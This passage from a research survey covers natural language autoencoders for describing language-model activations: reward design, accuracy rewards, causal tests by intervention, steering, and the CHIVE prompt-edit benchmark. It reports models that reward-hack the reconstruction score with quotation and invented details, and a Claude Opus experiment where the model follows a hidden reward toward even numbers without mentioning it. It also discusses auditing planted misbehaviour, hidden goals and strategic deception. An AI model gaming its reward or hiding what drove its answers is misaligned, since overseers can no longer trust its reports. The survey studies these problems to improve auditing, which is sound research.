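Here *h* is the activation, and μ(*z*) is the average of all the activations that could have led to the description *z*. The dot product *u* · μ(*z*) is largest when *u* points in the same direction as μ(*z*), and it then equals the length of μ(*z*). The lowest possible error is therefore

2 − 2 ‖μ(*z*)‖

Only the average of the activations affects the reward. A more detailed description that rules out half the possibilities but leaves the average unchanged earns no extra reward.

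In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The last row of the table adds another description for comparison.

| Description | Remaining possibilities | Average | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | Right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |

Both descriptions halve the number of possibilities, so each carries 1 bit of information. Only "right or up" improves the score, because the activations it leaves possible are close together.

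Real activations are unlikely to come in exact opposites, so information that gets no reward at all is probably rare. More often, the reward will be too low for information that leaves several widely separated possibilities. This explains how true and useful information can go unrewarded, but not, by itself, why false claims would increase.

### Flow-NLA

To reward this kind of information, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise:

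*x* = *a h* + *b* ε, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

ε is random noise, and *a* and *b* set the mixture. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), or right, and the noisy copy, divided by *a*, is (0.55, 0.5). This point is almost as close to up as it is to right. At the noise level in their example, the best estimate without a description is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, and left is too far away to be likely. The best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), and the error falls to 0.01.

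The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over a range of noise levels:

Reward = −½ ∫ E ‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(*a*²/*b*²) runs from −8, which is almost pure noise, to 8, which is almost none. The ends of the range contribute little. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can do without the description, and with pure noise the task reduces to predicting the average again. Over the whole range, "horizontal" gains about 0.69 nats, which is the 1 bit that it carries.

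The table compares the ordinary method with Flow-NLA for the same three models.

| Model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects | Source properties classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | Ordinary | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
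| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The descriptions stayed about as informative and contained fewer errors, although for Qwen and Apertus they became slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. Most claims were still unsupported. The error rate ended near or below its level after the warm start, so Flow-NLA mainly prevented training from adding errors.

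The new reward still doesn't compare the description with the facts, so it would stay the same if the description changed the labels and the reconstructor changed them back. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. They also note that they ran the methods differently, which makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

### Abilities that peak early

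Bazzani and Mossing tested how longer training affects performance on the tasks auditors care about. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B with four versions of the method, three times each, and averaged the results. In the first 100 iterations, results on every evaluation improved sharply. Over the next 400, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the evaluation results diverged.

Descriptions kept getting better at revealing a model's secret word in the game of Taboo and at naming concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. They stopped improving at revealing a blogger's age group and at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They got worse at revealing the period in which a book was written and at naming a technique that the model could have used to solve a math problem without writing out any steps.

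The book's period was one of the three attributes that Qwen3-8B usually identified more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Training for the score can therefore bring out information that the model fails to report, then remove some of it.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this happens because space is limited, so information that raises the score more displaces information that helps an auditor but does little for the reconstruction. Quotation is one likely replacement. When they gave a verbalizer 12 consecutive activations instead of one, its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of a description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA, so quotation alone could supply most of the score.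 In this case, the extra quotation did little visible harm to the evaluations.

Where abilities stopped improving, the activations may lack the information. In either case, the version with the highest FVE may not be the best one for auditing.

### Adding accuracy to the reward

One remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing trained for 50 more iterations with an additional reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared the descriptions with the text and with several possible continuations. Specific, correct claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. Claims the judge could not check, such as those about the model's internal state, did not affect it. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that descriptions became less likely to mention concepts added to the activations.

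With such supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One source text was about a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's description mentioned a student organisation at Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago, both invented. The NLA supervised throughout training produced "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is accurate but much less detailed.

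The score can reward leaving details out. If a correct detail adds 1 point, a false one subtracts 1 point and the verbalizer's guesses are right 20% of the time, each guess loses 0.6 points on average. Omitting the detail doesn't change the score. When the activation doesn't contain the detail, a vague description is the honest one. But Bazzani and Mossing judged that their long supervision had reduced false claims by making descriptions more hedged, without making them more informative.

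A simpler reward gave promising results in a forum experiment on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The author added a reward for the share of names, numbers and similar details that appear word for word in the text. Over 800 further steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The experiment used the same word-for-word match to reward and measure accuracy, so some of the gain may have come from copying. The steady FVE still shows that the reconstructor did not need so many false details. If the reconstruction score barely distinguishes true details from false ones, a modest reward for true ones can be enough to make explanations more accurate.

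Judging accuracy against the source text also worked in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to recover the text behind an activation and rewards them for getting the gist, details and wording right. On clinical summaries, these models invented patients' names far less often than models trained to answer questions about activations. Such rewards rely on the source text, so they can correct false claims about what a model has read, but not about what it has inferred or intends.

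Rewarding claims for being grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on them, was less successful. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports two attempts. Both raised the reward, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement at any threshold. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

Another forum experiment trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B with a reward penalty for each token in its descriptions. A small penalty shortened descriptions by 28% with almost no change in FVE, and a penalty twice as large shortened them by about 40% and lowered FVE by 0.015. The author had accidentally left the reconstructor untrained during reinforcement learning, but got similar results after correcting this for two of the penalties. Much of an ordinary description therefore contributes little to the score, and leaving it out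 saves compute. The experiment did not measure whether the shorter descriptions were more accurate. The largest penalty usually reduced descriptions to a few words repeated from the end of the text.

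## Causes: whether a passing description says what a state does

Rewards based on the source text can correct a description's claims about that text, but a safety investigator usually wants to know why the model acted as it did. That requires a causal explanation, which describes what would change if an internal state were different. For example, if a model answers "Austin" because one of its activations represents Texas, then it would answer "Sacramento" if that activation represented California.

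Let *f*(*h*) be the model's output when one of its activations is *h* and everything else stays the same. A causal claim predicts *f*(*h′*) for some altered activation *h′*. A round trip only compares *h* with *R*(*z*), the activation rebuilt from the description *z*, and does not use *f*.

### Testing a cause by changing it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have worked out Texas first, or it might have memorised "Austin" as the answer. To find out, the researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the original using 30 million features that people can label. They drew an attribution graph of how these features influenced one another and the answer. The graph showed both a path through Texas and a shortcut that skipped it.

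The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis about Claude. They sorted the features into named groups, then changed the activity of each group in the original model.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" becomes less active, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Texas" hardly changes, but "say a capital" becomes less active |
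| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with these made the model answer with the capital of California, which suggests that the Texas features had contributed to the original answer.

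The test isn't fully independent of the replacement model, which supplied the features. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, so a badly wrong account would probably have failed it. The method's main weakness is coverage. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Reading an attribution graph used to take hours of human work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling of features. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic method found the intermediate state or country in 97. It missed the step in two, and the graph for the remaining question contained no such step. Causal hypotheses now take much less work to produce, but someone still has to test them by intervening.

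### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a round trip can't take the place of an intervention. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs a description that picks out which activation it is.
2. A description can pick out an activation while giving a false account of what it does.
3. A good reconstruction therefore does not test the account of what the activation does.

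In one example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation and the second describes its role. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first clause alone, deleting the second does not change the score. Replacing the second clause with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector. An intervention could distinguish these accounts, because suppressing the activation should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly only if the original account is right.

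Premise 1 is correct about the training objective, although a description can pick out an activation more or less precisely. Denamganaï's tests showed that matching a description to its activation is easy, but the reconstruction score also rewards closer reconstructions. If the reconstruction were perfect, *R*(*z*) would equal *h*, and the rebuilt activation would have all the effects of the original. Even then, a reader would have to run the model to learn what those effects were, and the clause about softening bad news would have no more support than before.

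Premise 2 needs only one possible case, and the relabelled weather reports provide one, since every false sentence identified the right weather. The existing experiments hardly address how often real descriptions misstate a state's role. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted true and false claims from descriptions, but only claims about the input text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* checks descriptions claim by claim but explicitly excludes the model's later computation from its definition of faithfulness.

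Šekrst and Geld also argue that those deletions show the reconstructor responding to a claim's closeness to the text rather than its truth, because false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. The results would also fit if the related claims helped because they were partly true.

The conclusion follows if it means only that a good score does not guarantee a true account of the state's role. A good score could still be evidence that an account is true if true accounts tend to score better than false ones. There is some reason to expect this. Scientists generally prefer short theories that predict a lot, partly because such theories are more likely to be true. An NLA description also has to convey a lot in few words. If a model has already formed a plan to end a line with "rabbit", stating that plan may be the most concise way to describe its activation.

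The reconstructor has to predict the activation, not what the activation causes. A short summary of the preceding text may predict it just as well as an account of the model's plan. Training results also give little support to the idea that explanations become more truthful as they predict activations better. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a normal NLA's claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. Brevity alone doesn't seem to help either, since the largest length penalty in the forum experiment mostly produced words copied from the end of the text. These results concern claims about the text, so true accounts of what a state does might still have an advantage that nobody has measured.

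The usual advice is to treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that other means are often missing where people most want to use NLAs, such as in studying hidden goals and strategic deception. They include evaluation awareness among these cases, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran several checks on it. Those checks show that something in the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but Šekrst and Geld argue that it could be a response to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting instead of a belief about being tested.

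### Steering with an edited description

An NLA can also help test its own descriptions, because the reconstructor can turn an edit to the text into a change to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation *h*, producing the text *z*.
2. The researchers edit the text, producing *z′*.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each text, and the researchers calculate the difference, Δ = *R*(*z′*) − *R*(*z*).
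4. They add this difference to the model's activation, at a strength set by α, and let the model continue writing:

*h* → *h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

In the rhyme experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped using "rabbit". Only about half the attempts succeeded, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

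Lindsey and colleagues had already found independent evidence of planning in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the same line break. Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept there, the model ended the line with "habit". Changing such features at other positions did not affect the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where planning takes place. Adding the difference is an easier test to pass, because it keeps the parts of the activation that the description missed. It can also magnify a small change, because when α is 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation, however little the edit changed the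 reconstruction. The Opus result from adding the difference therefore shows that the direction of the edit matters, but not that the description captured enough to specify the plan by itself.

A vector derived from the word "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked it for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

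The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting differences, and added the average at one token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's latent belief about the situation, and that this belief influenced its choice of number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as if the prompt had included a statement that even numbers were penalised. This would show that the activation can influence the choice, but the activation could encode a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs.

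The experiment can't settle this, because the vector removes "reward" and adds "penalty" at the same time. Removing the reward content alone would be a better test. If the model then went back to odd numbers, reward information must have been present and influenced its even answers. The suppression experiments on the Dallas prompt use this kind of removal. The effect is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the formula greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour on Anthropic's public service.

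In both experiments, the causal evidence came from the model's behaviour after steering, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check for any clause about what an activation does. If editing the clause leaves the reconstruction unchanged, they would label the clause "unverified". If the reconstruction changes, the tester can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause implies. They would also list identifying and characterising clauses separately, and require an intervention before an audit could count a characterising clause as a finding.

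This check would need few resources, but it has the same weakness they found in the reward experiment. An edit could change the model's behaviour by adding its own content, even if the original clause was false. One possible control is to add the same vector in cases where the description never contained the clause. If the vector worked equally well there, the result would not support the original clause.

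### Predicting the effects of prompt edits

Changing the prompt is another way to test a causal claim, and it doesn't require access to a model's internals. It shows which part of the prompt caused a behaviour, but not which activation carried the effect. Karvonen and colleagues automated these tests in a system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, so the parameter names were largely responsible.

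CHIVE finds and investigates behaviours in four steps:

1. The model being studied writes 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. An Opus agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for every response.
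4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the cases with high scores.

The researchers use the measured effects of the edits, rather than the explanation, as ground truth. From these effects they make claims of the form "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, count it as false if the edit changed the rate by at most 15, and discard anything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from hypotheses that the agent thought worth testing.

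Further filters removed vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### No improvement over the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether reading a model's activations helps an observer predict its behaviour. This is a form of counterfactual simulatability in which the tool's output serves as the explanation. The observer was a language model that read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The observer could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

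The table shows the chance that an observer gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

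No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform much worse. The researchers also found no improvement with a second target model, with more tool calls, without the filters, or after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions that the observer read stated that one caused the other for only 3, or 0.6%. Checking every token of the transcript raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints of a connection appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the observer could infer from the transcript.

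The tools did influence the observer's answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The observer probably took the absence of a stated cause as evidence that there was no cause.

In one example, a user asked about goals set by Twitch streamers, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared only as the default setting of another tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the observer concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and lowered its probability for the true claim from 56% to 32%. The descriptions were relevant to the name but misleading about why Gemma used it.

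The NLA was more useful when Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The descriptions never mentioned this limitation, and the observer correctly inferred that a reminder to reply in natural language would not change the recommendation.

These results support Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining it. They don't show that the reconstruction objective is the cause, because activation oracles, which are trained on questions and answers instead, did not help either.

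### Why the same tools help in auditing games

In the auditing game, agents with an NLA did better at finding the root cause of a model's planted misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to how researchers plant such behaviour. Narrow training leaves traces of concepts that don't appear in the prompt, such as the secret word in the game of Taboo, and an auditor can look for anything out of place. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt, like the name "max", so finding that concept in a description is unsurprising and doesn't show that it caused anything.

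They suggest several reasons the tools fail to show the connection. A single activation may not contain it, in which case researchers would need to examine the model's weights or circuits. Or the activation may contain it, but finding it would require better tools or better ways of using them.

The benchmark covers only behaviours that a prompt edit can explain, and anyone with access to the model could test those by running the edit. The tools would be more valuable where no such test exists, for example to find out whether unspoken evaluation awareness affected an answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore regard their result as a bad sign for these harder cases, but the benchmark does not measure performance on them. They also don't know how high a score is possible, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

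NLAs might still be useful for suggesting causes that people wouldn't think of. To test this, the researchers described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models without giving the causes. These included the unexpected replies in Russian and the ignored calculator result. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had suggested was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result weakens the claim that an NLA was needed to find the hypotheses, although it doesn't affect the evidence that later confirmed them.

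### Training models to predict the effects of edits

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially on new conversations, on simulated safety tests excluded from training, and on questions with planted hints. On the conversations and safety tests, they scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. The improvement generalised more broadly than Hase and Potts found when they trained models to reveal the influence of hints.

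One test gave Qwen3-8B moral questions in which the user had stated an opinion. Before training, the model always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change the verdict and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model still gave this answer too rarely, identifying only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

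These gains do not seem to come from a model reading its own internal state. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of them, then repeated the experiment with data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so an outside observer could learn just as much from the same examples, at least with this amount of data.

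Training the models to write out the causes in full was less successful. Their explanations helped weaker observers predict the effects of edits but made stronger observers less accurate. The explanations contained specific, confident predictions, many of which were wrong.
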